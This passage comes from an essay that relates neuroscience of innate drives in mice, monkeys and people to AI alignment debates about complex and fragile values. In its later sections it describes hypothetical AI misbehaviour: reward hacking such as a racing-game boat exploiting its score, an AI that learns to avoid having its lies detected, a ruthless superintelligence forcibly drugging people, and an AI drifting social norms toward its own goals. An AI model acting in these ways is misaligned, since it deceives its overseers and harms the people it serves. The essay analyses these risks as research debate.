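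The escape circuit leads from the superior colliculus to the periaqueductal grey, another part of the brainstem, which starts the run. Evolution seems to have adjusted this circuit to suit different habitats. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, compared laboratory-born deer mice of two closely related species, one from dense vegetation and one from open fields. When a dark disc loomed overhead, 21 of 28 mice of the dense-vegetation species ran, against 6 of 26 of the open-field species, which mostly froze. With no shelter in the box, 17 of 23 and 1 of 20 ran, respectively.

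Both species detected the disc equally well, and their superior colliculi responded to a similar degree. The species differed further along the pathway, in the periaqueductal grey. Stimulating neurons there made mice of the first species speed up, but not those of the second. Damping the same neurons made the first species escape as late as the second. The mice were born in a laboratory and so had no experience of hawks, but differences in how mothers of the two species treat their young could still have affected their behaviour.

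Experience can also change the innate circuit. Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, blocked the way to the shelter and showed mice the looming disc repeatedly at increasing contrast. When the barrier was gone, the mice rarely fled, having apparently learned that the disc was harmless. The researchers then used light to switch off part of the visual cortex at different stages:

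| When the visual areas were off | Result |
|---|---|
| Before any learning | Mice fled as usual |
| During learning | Mice did not learn, and went on fleeing |
| After learning | Mice still ignored the disc |

The cortex was therefore necessary for learning to ignore the disc, but not for the original fear or for remembering what was learned. Mederos and colleagues traced the memory to the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a small region next to the thalamus whose neurons can block escape by inhibiting the superior colliculus. During learning, the neurons in this region that receive signals from the cortex began to respond more strongly to the disc. When the researchers switched off the region in nine trained mice, the mice started fleeing again. The mice stopped fleeing as soon as the researchers switched it back on.

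The first result in the table is what Byrnes would expect, since the innate fear did not need these cortical areas. The third counts against the view that learned content is stored only in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Byrnes does not have to hold that view, because a region that works from birth may also change later. But the experiment shows that the cortex can permanently alter an innate reaction to a particular sight. If the human brain does the same, an adult's innate reactions may differ from the ones evolution supplied.

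### A circuit for parenting

Caring for the young is closer to a value than running from a shadow is. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while virgin females and mated mice of both sexes look after them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) found a group of neurons at the front of the hypothalamus that produce the signalling molecule galanin and are active when either sex cares for pups. Destroying these neurons severely impaired parenting in both sexes. When the researchers activated the neurons in virgin males, the mice stopped attacking pups and groomed them instead.

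*Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018) showed that these neurons form several groups with different functions, each sending its fibres mainly to one other part of the brain. The researchers used light to activate the groups separately, in sets of about ten mice. Activating the fibres that lead to the periaqueductal grey made virgin males and females groom pups more and stopped the males from attacking, but it did not make them try harder to reach pups behind a barrier.

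The fibres to the ventral tegmental area, which sends dopamine to the striatum, had the opposite pattern of effects. Activating them made mice of both sexes climb the barrier more often but did not change how they treated the pups. Some males climbed over and then attacked the pups. When the researchers silenced these fibres in ten virgin females, the females climbed less.

A few neurons in the hypothalamus can make a mouse want to reach pups, and others can make it treat them gently. This supports the idea that evolution supplies separate inborn drives, as Yudkowsky supposed, and that they come from the Steering Subsystem. It also shows that one such drive may contain very little, since a mouse that climbs a barrier to reach a pup and then bites it does not value the pup's welfare. Parental care depends on both groups of neurons, which normally work together.

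Kohl and colleagues call the circuits hard-wired. They reason that caring for young takes effort and brings the parent no immediate benefit, so evolution must have built the drive in. The effect on virgin males is better evidence, since these mice had never raised pups. But every mouse in the study had been raised by a mother, so the study did not test whether the circuit forms without one. Experience also affects how the circuit operates, because males begin to care for pups only after mating. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* reviews this change and notes that research on rats had linked the same area to mothering long before anyone identified the galanin neurons.

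### Counting kinds of neuron

These experiments each examine one circuit. In 2023 several teams published catalogues of cells across the entire mouse brain, which allow a broader comparison. The teams recorded which genes were active in millions of individual cells, grouped cells with similar patterns into types, and mapped where each type occurs. One team, led by Zizhen Yao, sorted about four million cells into 5,322 groups.

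In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who had led the work on another of these atlases, compared the number of neurons in each brain region with the number of neuron types. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum have the greatest variety of types. Different parts of the cortex contain largely the same types in slightly different proportions. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, most small regions have types of their own.

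Chen and Macosko explain this with Byrnes's two subsystems, and use his names for them. They describe the relationship as a power law:

number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵏ

They say k is below 1 in the Learning Subsystem and above 1 in the Steering Subsystem. Suppose one region has ten times as many neurons as another. If k is 0.2, it will have only about 1.6 times as many types, but if k is 1.2, it will have about 16 times as many. In their view, a learning region grows by adding copies of the same parts, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network without rewriting its code. This might be how the human line doubled the size of its cortex, compared with that of chimpanzees, in about six million years. By contrast, a region that controls innate behaviour needs new parts for each new task.

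Cell types could indicate innate wiring because genes can specify connections only between neurons that differ in some detectable way. For example, suppose the genome specifies that neurons that detect low blood sugar must connect to those that produce hunger. Growing fibres can make the right connections only if each group carries a distinctive molecule, and cells with distinctive molecules are likely to show up as a separate type. Learned connections don't need such labels, because experience can strengthen a connection between two cells that started out the same. The number of types in a region is therefore a rough measure of how many parts of it the genome can specify separately, using the kind of fixed address that Turner said learned concepts lack.

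The inference is indirect, however, because the atlases show which genes a cell uses but not what the cell does or whether its connections depend on experience. Genes can also guide the wiring of similar cells by giving each a different amount of one molecule according to its position, and these differences may not make the cells separate types. Cell types also don't match behaviours one to one, since many neurons in the hypothalamus are active during several kinds of behaviour. The number of types depends partly on how finely researchers divide the cells.

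The thalamus is a particular problem for the argument. It is one of the regions with many types of neurons, but Byrnes regards it as largely part of the cortex's learning machinery, and Chen and Macosko leave it out of both subsystems. If such a region can still mainly serve learning, a variety of neuron types is a less reliable sign of innate behaviour.

A long list of cell types also doesn't imply a long list of values, because some innate circuits control bodily functions. One of the preprint's main examples is swallowing, in which the brainstem has to coordinate dozens of muscles while keeping food out of the airway. Breathing, body temperature and posture need special circuits too. The atlases are good evidence that the innate part of the brain is complicated, which counts against seeing it as a handful of crude rewards, but they don't show how much of that complexity concerns what an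 animal wants.

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it is not independent support for Byrnes. Its authors thank him in the acknowledgements for inspiring the idea of the subsystems and for help with the writing. They also thank Adam Marblestone, who had already cited the 2023 atlas from Chen's team in support of Byrnes in an essay for Asterisk. The cell counts are separate evidence, but the interpretation comes from a small group of people who have talked to one another.

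### Does the cortex know about faces?

Byrnes and his opponents can both accept that the brainstem has innate circuits. They disagree about the cortex, where the best-studied case is a set of areas that respond more strongly to faces than to anything else. These areas are in much the same places in different people, and monkeys have similar ones, so an evolutionary psychologist might take them to be innate face detectors.

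For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised three monkeys whose keepers wore welding masks, so that the animals saw hands, bodies and objects but no faces. Brain scans later showed areas that responded to hands, as in ordinary monkeys, but no normal face areas. The monkeys did not prefer to look at faces either, and looked more at hands.

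Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys need to see faces for face areas to form or to survive. An innate area might therefore have been present at birth and then been taken over by other functions because it wasn't used. With only three animals, it is also hard to know how much the result varies. But a cortex with a finished face detector that worked without practice should not have produced this result.

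The monkeys' lack of interest in faces seems to conflict with the preference that Morton and Johnson described in babies. It also conflicts with an earlier experiment by Yoichi Sugita (2008), who kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for six months to two years. When he then showed them pictures, they looked longer at faces than at other objects. Human babies stop following face-like drawings in their second month, so Arcaro's monkeys may have started with a similar preference and lost it before anybody tested them. If so, the innate preference needs the right experience soon after birth to have a lasting effect.

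Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues provided the main evidence on the other side in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus* (2020). They asked people who had been blind from birth to feel 3D-printed faces and other objects in a brain scanner. An area in the lower part of the cortex responded more to the faces than to the other objects, in about the same place as the face area of sighted people. The area can therefore form in people who have never seen a face, and its usual location can't depend only on which part of the eye people use to look at faces.

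The participants were adults who could have learned about faces by touch over many years, so the study doesn't show that they were born with the concept. Ratan Murty and colleagues suggest that the area's long-range connections determine where it forms. This fits Byrnes's model, in which the genome lays down the large-scale wiring and experience supplies the content. On this reading the two studies agree, because the monkeys had the usual connections but no faces to learn from, while the blind adults had both the connections and faces they could touch.

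This result fits Turner's argument less well. He argued that genes could not depend on the location of a learned concept, partly because functional areas develop so differently in blind people's brains. But in this study a learned category appeared in the expected place without any vision. A scanner can't distinguish single neurons, so the cells that represent a particular face, or the idea of a person, may still differ from one brain to the next. But if the patch of cortex is predictable, a genetic mechanism would only have to pick out the right cells within a much smaller area. Turner's later estimate of 30 per cent fits this evidence better than his earlier 3 per cent.

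### Laughter, shame and sympathy

None of these experiments explains how an innate circuit could respond to a friend's disappointment. Byrnes's answer relies on learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, like the one in his cake example. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes how this could work for laughter. Circuits in the hypothalamus make a young animal laugh when it detects slight signs of danger, such as tickling, but is otherwise safe. A Thought Assessor learns which situations lead to laughter, and over the years these come to include jokes and awkward moments that involve no physical danger.

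Researchers have found circuits for such laughter in tickled rats. The rest of the account, from tickling to jokes, is conjecture. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, mostly in the striatum and nearby structures, but nobody has identified the one for laughter.

Marblestone has better evidence that a reward can depend on something learned. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the adult song it has memorised. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a potential mate. The bird's genes cannot contain the particular song it heard, but they seem to have built a system that rewards the bird for matching it. This is compatible with Turner's argument, because the bird learned the song by hearing it. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to different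 compartments of a learning centre, so even a tiny brain can use many separate teaching signals.

Computer models show that very simple innate cues can lead to more abstract concepts. The essay describes a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman and two colleagues, which starts with a detector for one thing moving another. Since the mover is usually a hand, the model learns to recognise hands. It then works out the direction of a person's gaze, using the assumption that people tend to look at hands. A child that can follow an adult's gaze is in a much better position to learn from the adult. The model shows that such a sequence is possible, but a child's brain may learn these things differently.

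In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes sketched a similar route to sympathy. Innate circuits first detect another person from simple signs such as a face or a voice. A Thought Assessor learns to predict this detection, so merely thinking about someone produces the same signal. While the signal is on, the brainstem treats the feelings the brain is imagining as the other person's. An innate rule then makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and their pain unpleasant, and does the reverse for an enemy. Byrnes suggests that the same process produces the wish to be liked when the other person is thinking about oneself.

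This improves on his 2019 account, which left unclear how innate circuits could tell a person's own feelings from someone else's. If it is right, a short rule and a few crude detectors could make people care about almost anyone they know, and genes would not have to encode a concept of friendship. But it is still a sketch of a circuit that nobody has found. The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, calls his theory "far from validated in its details" and says his ideas about social instincts are not yet fully worked out.

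Evidence from people is scarce. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which electrical stimulation deep in the brain caused despair, shame or reckless generosity. These cases suggest that the hypothalamus and midbrain can set off complex emotions, as Byrnes would predict. They do not show how those regions come to produce shame in appropriate situations. One patient experienced déjà vu, which involves memory, so the current evidently also affects parts of the brain shaped by learning.

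The preprint also describes compassion, social bonding and curiosity as innate drives of the Steering Subsystem. Some evidence from animals supports this for social bonding. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. Nobody has comparable evidence for honesty, fairness or the love of truth, and such evidence would be hard to obtain from mice.

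Marblestone proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. Baier and colleagues did something similar when they traced a difference in fear between two kinds of deer mice to one part of the brainstem. But they knew which response to measure and could provoke it with a black disc. To study friendliness the same way, researchers would first have to find out which signals trigger it. Marblestone expects that mapping the brain well enough to do this would take very large projects and many years.

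## What became of complexity and fragility, 2021 to 2026

If people learn most of their desires under the guidance of innate rewards, the rewards and the learned desires could each be complex or fragile. In his early essays, Yudkowsky mostly didn't distinguish between the two. In the later debate, the complexity seems to lie mainly in the learned desires, while Byrnes has come to think that the fragility lies mainly in the rewards.

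### Where the detail comes from

One reader in the forum debates questioned whether a small genome was compatible with the thesis that value is complex. If the genome is small, the reader reasoned, then whatever generates human values, apart from what people learn from their environment, should be no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector.

A short innate reward function is compatible with the thesis that human values are complex if the thesis concerns the values people end up with. Byrnes guessed that the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of informal code to describe, and an adult's desires millions or billions. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he describes an innate reward function in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and so on for "dozens of other things". Fifty such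 items at a hundred lines each would make 5,000 lines, or a quarter of a megabyte at 50 bytes a line. A billion lines of desires would be 200,000 times as long.

These are guesses about a program that nobody has written. Byrnes warns that a phrase like "pain is bad" is shorthand for circuits in the hypothalamus that trigger and block one another, so the number of items depends on how one divides the circuits. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, he objected to Pope and Turner's description of the rewards as crude. He thinks the rewards are intricate, though much less so than what people learn from them.

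The billions of lines may also overstate how complex the desires are, because much of a description of what somebody wants is a description of the world. Byrnes, for example, likes the Charles River, probably in part because of genes that affect his sense of beauty, and he would like it a little more if he had had his first kiss there. A sentence is enough to explain this to someone who already knows about rivers, Boston and kissing, but a description written from nothing would have to explain those too.

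Kolmogorov complexity has a version for this situation. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it receives y as an input, and apart from a small constant it is never more than K(x). For an AI that already has a detailed world model, the relevant quantity is

K(values | world model)

and this could be far smaller than K(values). A sympathetic account of shard theory makes a similar point about people. Shards can be very simple rules, it argues, and most of the complexity of a mind comes from the world model to which the rules apply. The old claim that no one could write human values on a page of Python assumed a program that starts out knowing nothing. It could be true even if a page would suffice for a machine that understood every word on it.

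### Kosoy's two measures

To say how much of a value comes from genes, one needs a way of dividing the credit. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that "directly specified" is an ill-defined idea. Any A can specify any B if one may choose the code freely, because the missing information can go into the code. She proposed starting from two functions instead:

brain = f(genome, environment)

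property = h(brain)

The function h picks out one feature of the brain, such as whether its owner loves a particular river. One can then ask how much information the genome carries about that feature, and how much the environment does. The measure for this is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another:

I(genome; property) = H(property) − H(property | genome)

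H is uncertainty in bits. It is zero when the answer is certain and 1 for the toss of a fair coin.

Suppose a town has four genomes and four upbringings, with all 16 combinations equally common. Two of the genomes give people a strong sense of natural beauty, and one of the upbringings is beside the river. People come to love the river only if they have both, which happens in 2 of the 16 combinations. The uncertainty about whether a random resident loves the river is 0.54 bits. Learning the resident's genome removes 0.14 bits, and learning their upbringing removes 0.29. Learning both removes all the uncertainty, so the remaining 0.11 bits come only from knowing the two together.

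Knowing someone's upbringing therefore removes about twice as much uncertainty about this desire as knowing their genome, but only in this town. If every child grew up beside the river, upbringing would remove none of the uncertainty and the genome would remove all of it. If everyone everywhere dislikes pain, there is no uncertainty to remove, so both contributions are zero, however firmly genes specify the dislike. Heritability has the same defect because it also depends on differences between people.

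Kosoy's other suggestion avoids this. She asked whether it is harder to change the property by changing the genome or by changing the environment, and proposed measuring difficulty by the fraction of inputs that give the desired result. Expressed in bits, that is

difficulty = log₂(1 ÷ fraction)

Take 1,024 possible genomes that build different reward systems, most of which no living person has, and 1,024 possible upbringings. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

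| Property | Genomes that produce it, with upbringing fixed | Upbringings that produce it, with genome fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of pain | 16 of 1,024 (6 bits) | 1,020 of 1,024 (less than 0.01 bits) |
| Love of this river | 512 of 1,024 (1 bit) | 1 of 1,024 (10 bits) |

Almost any childhood produces the dislike of pain in someone with the right genome, while the love of the river takes an unusual childhood and a fairly common kind of genome. This measure is closer to fragility than to complexity, because it shows which changes would destroy a value. It too depends on a choice, namely which alternatives to count. Hardly any random string of DNA would build a living animal, so every desire would look genetic if random strings were counted.

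Kosoy tentatively thought that the majority comes from genes, because people are broadly similar. She guessed that feral children grow up with serious problems mainly because they cannot think in language, and that people follow the social incentives around them without permanently adopting their culture's values. Turner replied that similarity can come from learning. Nearly all brains develop edge detectors because these are useful for seeing, and he did not count that as genes specifying them directly. His point weakens Kosoy's inference, because people's environments are broadly similar too. Almost everyone grows up with gravity, faces and somebody who feeds them.

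### A different childhood or a different reward

The twin and adoption studies suggest that ordinary changes in upbringing make little lasting difference to personality or general political outlook. Miller suggested an evolutionary reason why rewards, at least, should resist such influence. If other people could easily change what somebody really wants, they would do so for their own benefit, so selection should have made the circuits that track what matters for survival and reproduction hard to manipulate.

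Experience has more effect on whom and what people care about. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, observes that some people care about the feelings of flies and others do not. Someone who regards bees as automatons may begin to care about them after reading a blog post or finding that admired friends now do. The reverse can also happen. Another writer says that very few people before the eighteenth century had any intuition of utilitarian compassion, which extends equally to everyone, but that some people today feel it viscerally after enough exposure to the idea. If so, reasoning and culture can greatly change whom and what innate sympathy covers.

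Changes to the rewards themselves may do more damage. In the discussion of *Reward function design* (2025), Byrnes says that people's innate drives differ in strength, and that nearly every drive leaves people badly disturbed at either extreme. He would not know how to calculate the right strength for each drive and thinks people could find it only by experiment. He cites sociopaths he has known, who understood ethics but did not care about it, as an example of what happens when an otherwise normal life lacks social rewards.

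This comparison is not quite fair, because the studies of upbringing leave out the most unusual childhoods, while Byrnes's remark is about the most unusual reward settings. Ordinary differences in innate reward produce ordinary people who vary in kindness. The evidence does suggest that a normal childhood cannot reliably make up for a missing social reward.

The makers of an AI would also have powers that parents lack, since parents have no direct access to a child's reward centres and cannot read its thoughts. Byrnes thinks that programmers who could read an AI's thoughts perfectly, and who rewarded it whenever its plans were what they wanted, would eventually get an AI that shared their aims. Nobody has this skill, which he calls magical, but his argument implies that the weakness of human parenting is little evidence of how far training could shape a machine.

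### Ten bits of altruism

A commenter remarked that evolution did not fully succeed in making humans care about one another, since some people do not. Turner, crediting the idea to Pope, replied that this variation is good news because it suggests that good values are not so hard to reach.

If 1,024 randomly chosen people are ranked by altruism, the most altruistic will be far above the middle. Picking out that person takes only log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of selection. Turner concluded that a little pressure on whatever produces altruism, in genes and life experience together, could increase it enormously. He contrasted this with flying. People do not vary in their ability to fly, as one would expect of something that is hard to achieve by adjusting a human being.

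Ten bits of selection can make a considerable difference to altruism, though further bits add less. If altruism follows a bell curve, ten bits are enough to pick the most altruistic of 1,024 people, who will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Another ten bits, enough to pick the most altruistic of a million, would add only about 1.6 more.

The commenter took the argument to an extreme. If variation is good, choosing from all possible agents should be better still, because they vary more than people do. Yet almost none of them would care about people at all. The commenter concluded that humans must already be much closer to the target than a random agent, and that the argument depends mostly on this. The objection is correct. If only one possible agent in 2¹⁰⁰ cared about people, it would take 100 bits to find the first of them, and ten more bits would make a large difference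 only after that. Turner's claim survives because he had limited it to the human architecture, but it doesn't give engineers a way to reach that starting point.

Somebody also has to do the ranking, which is difficult in practice. The person with the highest score on a test of altruism may be the kindest or the best at appearing kind, and ten bits of selection will favour either.

Still, the argument counts against the idea that small changes are enough to ruin human values. Katja Grace had complained that Yudkowsky's examples delete a whole dimension of value. Human variation provides evidence about smaller changes, since everybody has a slightly different genome and childhood, and most people are recognisably decent. However, nobody has tested what such people would do with complete control of the future, which was the situation that worried Yudkowsky.

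### A mind without social rewards

Byrnes expects an AI without anything like human social rewards to be callous. He argued this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue with an imaginary optimist that he posted on 18 February 2026. The artificial superintelligence (ASI) he has in mind learns by reinforcement and plans with a world model, as he believes the brain does.

He argues that an AI able to found companies and run them for years, or to invent new sciences, must have some way of finding actions that work. He sees only two practical possibilities. The AI may imitate skilled humans, as he thinks today's language models mostly do, or it may want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism. Such a search uses any means available. An AI with the objective of making a human happy would maximise the probability that the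 human is happy, and might do so by forcibly drugging the person. An AI given a rule against lying would try only to avoid getting caught.

Humans also plan and learn from reward, and most of them are not like this. Byrnes attributes the difference to social instincts that evolution specifically gave people, and he thinks these instincts make people poor judges of what to expect from a machine. *6 reasons* lists intuitions that he connects with those instincts, including the sense that kindness is natural and that treating other people like a car engine is an anomaly.

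Byrnes does not think that programmers could supply the missing part with a sensible-looking instruction. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he challenges readers to write a reward function meant to support human well-being, and promises to explain how an AI could satisfy it in a way they would not want. *Reward function design* gives the general reason, which is that almost every reward function in the research literature responds only to an AI's outward behaviour and its results. Such a function can punish only the lies that are detected, so Byrnes expects the AI to learn to avoid detection. He compares a design with a hundred adjustable settings to a "100-dimensional snake pit", because adjusting them does not help if every setting is dangerous.

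In his theory, human social rewards respond partly to thoughts. He illustrates this with a big spider. Genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that a person only knows is nearby. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. A Thought Assessor prevents this by treating the belief that the spider is nearby as bad in itself. In the same way, believing that a distant friend is suffering can be unpleasant without any sight or sound of the friend.

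Byrnes's account places the fragility in a smaller part of the design than Yudkowsky's essays did. In the essays, the danger was that engineers would leave something out of a long list of finished values. In Byrnes's account, they might leave something out of a much shorter program, and the error would have wider effects because the AI would then learn everything else without the missing part.

The evidence for Byrnes's prediction is mixed. He appeals to the experience of people who built reinforcement learning systems before language models became dominant. Those systems often exploited flaws in their scoring. A well-known example is a boat in a racing game that earned a high score in a way its designers had not wanted. This is good evidence that such systems find loopholes, but weaker evidence that they would be callous, because the program controlling the boat had no information about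 people and so could not have shown either concern or indifference toward them.

### Sympathy without pride

In July 2026, Byrnes considered what would happen if programmers copied human social rewards into an AI. His *Notes* describe four of them. Sympathy Reward makes people care how their friends feel, and Approval Reward makes them want their friends' good opinion. The other two work in reverse for enemies, making people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight. Byrnes would leave these last two out.

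*Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* questions whether such a choice is always possible. An AI that can love its neighbour may necessarily be able to hate whoever kills that neighbour. The choice looks easier in Byrnes's scheme, where hostility depends on a reversed sign that programmers might leave out. But the scheme is a hypothesis about the brain, and love and hatred may have more in common than he supposes.

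Byrnes's prediction for an AI with Sympathy Reward alone closely resembles Yudkowsky's fragility stories. The AI would want people to feel as much pleasure and as little displeasure as possible. It might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips, or kill them and fill the universe with whatever matter feels the most pleasure. Byrnes does not consider this the worst possible future, but he wants a future of fun, friendship and adventure, in which people who prefer a normal life can have one. He thinks most people would agree.

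In humans, he argues, Approval Reward holds this tendency back. People constantly imagine how they look to those they admire, which gives rise to pride, a self-image, and a habit of respecting norms and other people's wishes. Sympathy without Approval Reward leads to a terrible outcome, and Approval Reward alone might produce a machine that brainwashes people into adoring it. On his account, losing a single reward is enough to ruin the future, however few rewards there are.

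Byrnes also presents an argument that the strength of a reward need not be set exactly. In his dialogue, a character called the optimist reasons that Sympathy Reward would overwhelm everything else if it were arbitrarily strong and do nothing if it were arbitrarily weak, so there should be a range in between where it matters without taking over. The pessimist replies that the argument is not airtight and leaves the range unspecified. Both remarks seem fair. On this view, deleting a reward is disastrous, but setting it slightly too high or too low may not be, which is the distinction Grace wanted.

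Even the right rewards might not be enough. Human social instincts have always come with a human body, culture and pace of learning. Byrnes warns against assuming that they would have the same effect in a machine, and he discusses three dangers.

The AI might sympathise with the wrong things. People seem to recognise one another by innate cues such as faces, speech sounds and soft touch, which reliably include relatives and exclude bacteria. An AI with different cues could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Elsewhere he mentions an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but not for humans.

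Sympathy might also slowly undermine the respect for norms meant to restrain it. Suppose an AI wants a universe full of pleasure but also wants to follow society's norms. Byrnes's pessimist fears that it would gradually and unintentionally shift those norms until they allowed what it wanted. The optimist replies that an AI with enough foresight would notice the drift and count it against its plans. Byrnes concludes that the problem is solvable in principle but could still arise if the two motives were badly balanced.

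Approval Reward might also work only among agents of roughly equal power. Byrnes's pessimist points out that people often behave honestly because they can imagine being caught, and a vastly more capable machine could make plans in which it can't imagine that happening. The optimist answers that people are also proud of their honesty in private, and cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and stayed fairly humble. One ruler is weak evidence, and Byrnes notes that Lee did not have absolute power. Byrnes concludes that some of these motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions. In his version of fragility, values therefore depend on upbringing and circumstances as well as rewards.

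### Selection or a single lifetime

These disagreements rest on a question about what AI training should be compared with. The traditional comparison was with natural selection. Yudkowsky relied on it in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a long list of reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Natural selection for inclusive fitness had produced people who do not pursue inclusive fitness, so he inferred that training an AI on an exact criterion will not make the AI want what the criterion measures.

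Byrnes had already proposed a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (March 2021):

| | Selection as training | A lifetime as training |
|---|---|---|
| What guides the process | Inclusive fitness | Innate rewards |
| What the process changes | The genome | Synapses |
| Counterpart in AI | An automated search that designs an AI from scratch | A training run, using a learning algorithm and reward function that people wrote |

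In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he credits evolution with the brain's learning algorithms and reward functions, but not with the intelligence that results from them. Programmers writing an AI's code would then play the role of evolution, and the training run would correspond to a childhood. He thinks automated searches will continue to play a small part in designing learning algorithms. He estimates that in current research they contribute at most a few hundred bits to an algorithm, such as the values of some settings, and people design the rest. Future programmers might also use such a search to set the strengths of an AI's innate drives.

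Pope made a related argument in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (August 2022). Selection could not adjust values directly. It could only change genes, which build a reward system and a learning process that then produce values in a particular environment. AI training adjusts the network itself, much as learning adjusts a brain. Evolution has also produced human values only once, whereas billions of people have formed values under the influence of innate rewards. Shard theory also used human learning to understand AI. Filan began his 2023 AXRP interview with Pope by asking why studying how people come to have desires should help anyone understand AI.

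In April 2023, Pope extended the criticism to the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's name for the idea that an AI's abilities may suddenly start to apply far more widely while its good behaviour does not. Soares, the president of MIRI, had based the idea on human history, in which people went from stone tools to spacecraft without much change in their genes. Pope attributed this progress to culture. A brain learns vastly faster than selection changes a genome, but for most of history nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on what they knew, progress sped up. Pope argued that AI training cannot gain a comparable speed-up from preserving what is learned, because it already starts from accumulated human knowledge.

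Jacob Cannell went further in October 2023 and denied that evolution had failed. Evolution selects for reproduction, and there are about eight billion humans, far more than any other ape, so large brains have been extremely good for the genes that produce them. This is a good answer to anyone who says that human intelligence has already diverged from what evolution selected for. It is less good as a forecast, and Yudkowsky was concerned with what a mind does once it has enough power to ignore the conditions that shaped it. Birth rates have fallen as people have become richer and gained access to contraception, and hardly anyone would choose to fill the galaxy with copies of their own DNA.

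Changing the comparison also leaves the gap between what trains a mind and what the mind wants in place. Turner finds the human case hopeful because people reliably come to care about real things such as dogs, food and family, if not inclusive fitness, even though genes can define reward only through shallow signals. Byrnes gives a less reassuring example in *Reward function design*. Many people avoid addictive drugs despite the reward, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward function. Most people approve of this, but a programmer who had written that reward function would see an agent rejecting its intended goal and altering the machinery to make the rejection permanent.

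Yudkowsky and Soares continued to argue from natural selection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Selection gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sucralose, a sweetener that has almost no energy. An observer who knew only what selection favoured would have struggled to predict this. In online answers published to accompany the book, they make a similar argument about curiosity, which adapts the old reply about boredom. They argue that an AI could work out when information is worth seeking without enjoying discovery as people do.

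Sucralose works as an example whether AI training is compared to evolution or to lifetime learning. Selection for energy produced a reward for sweetness, and that reward produced a demand for diet drinks. Byrnes and Pope have the better account of which stage resembles AI training, but Yudkowsky and Soares need only the more general claim that training does not reliably produce the goal the trainer intended. Evidence from single lifetimes supports that claim too, though children with similar rewards in similar surroundings do tend to grow up caring about similar things.

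Another exchange was about whether anything from the human case can carry over to AI. One critic argued that an AI will not face the evolutionary pressures that made people social, so plans that rely on empathy are hopelessly naive. Turner answered that by the same reasoning aeroplanes could not fly, since nobody bred them for flight. He is right that engineers can copy a result without repeating the evolution that produced it, but they have to understand the mechanism first, and nobody yet understands the mechanism behind sympathy.

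### Values learned from text

Language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which offers a route to human values that neither comparison anticipated. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should change minds about how hard human values are to specify. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had once presented it as very difficult to write a function that rates outcomes by human standards. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, could judge ordinary situations about as well as most people and explain its judgements. It would not have confused a mother's distance from a burning building with her rescue. Barnett concluded that engineers now had something close to such a function.

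Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had never expected a powerful AI to misunderstand human values, because a superintelligence would learn them in the course of learning about the world. The difficulty, they said, was making it act on them. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had made this point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Barnett had anticipated the reply. He claimed only that people can now consult a model's knowledge of ethics and could use it as a target for training another system, not that this knowledge proves the model cares.

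Barnett is right that one part of the old problem has become much easier. In the argument over smiling faces, Hibbard expected a better learner to find the category people had in mind, and on ordinary cases modern systems do. Partly because human values are complex, people thought that transferring them to a machine would take a great deal of painstaking work. Learning from text does most of that work automatically. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K(values | human writing) may be small even if K(values) is huge.

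According to the reply, two problems remain. A judge that gives good answers about ordinary situations may give bad ones about the strange arrangements a powerful optimiser would find, and making an AI want what the judge approves of brings back the problem of getting caught. Human sociopaths show that a person can understand ethics without caring about it. Whether a language model can do the same is a separate question, because its training differs from the evolution and childhood that shape a person.

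Byrnes accepts that current models are not ruthless, and attributes this to imitation, since they learned to produce what people would write and most people are not ruthless. A reader of his work on social rewards would sooner trust the morality of Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model, to rule the world than that of a randomly selected human. The reader thinks the morality people have worked out in language is better than their instincts, and that the task is to make an AI feel that morality viscerally.

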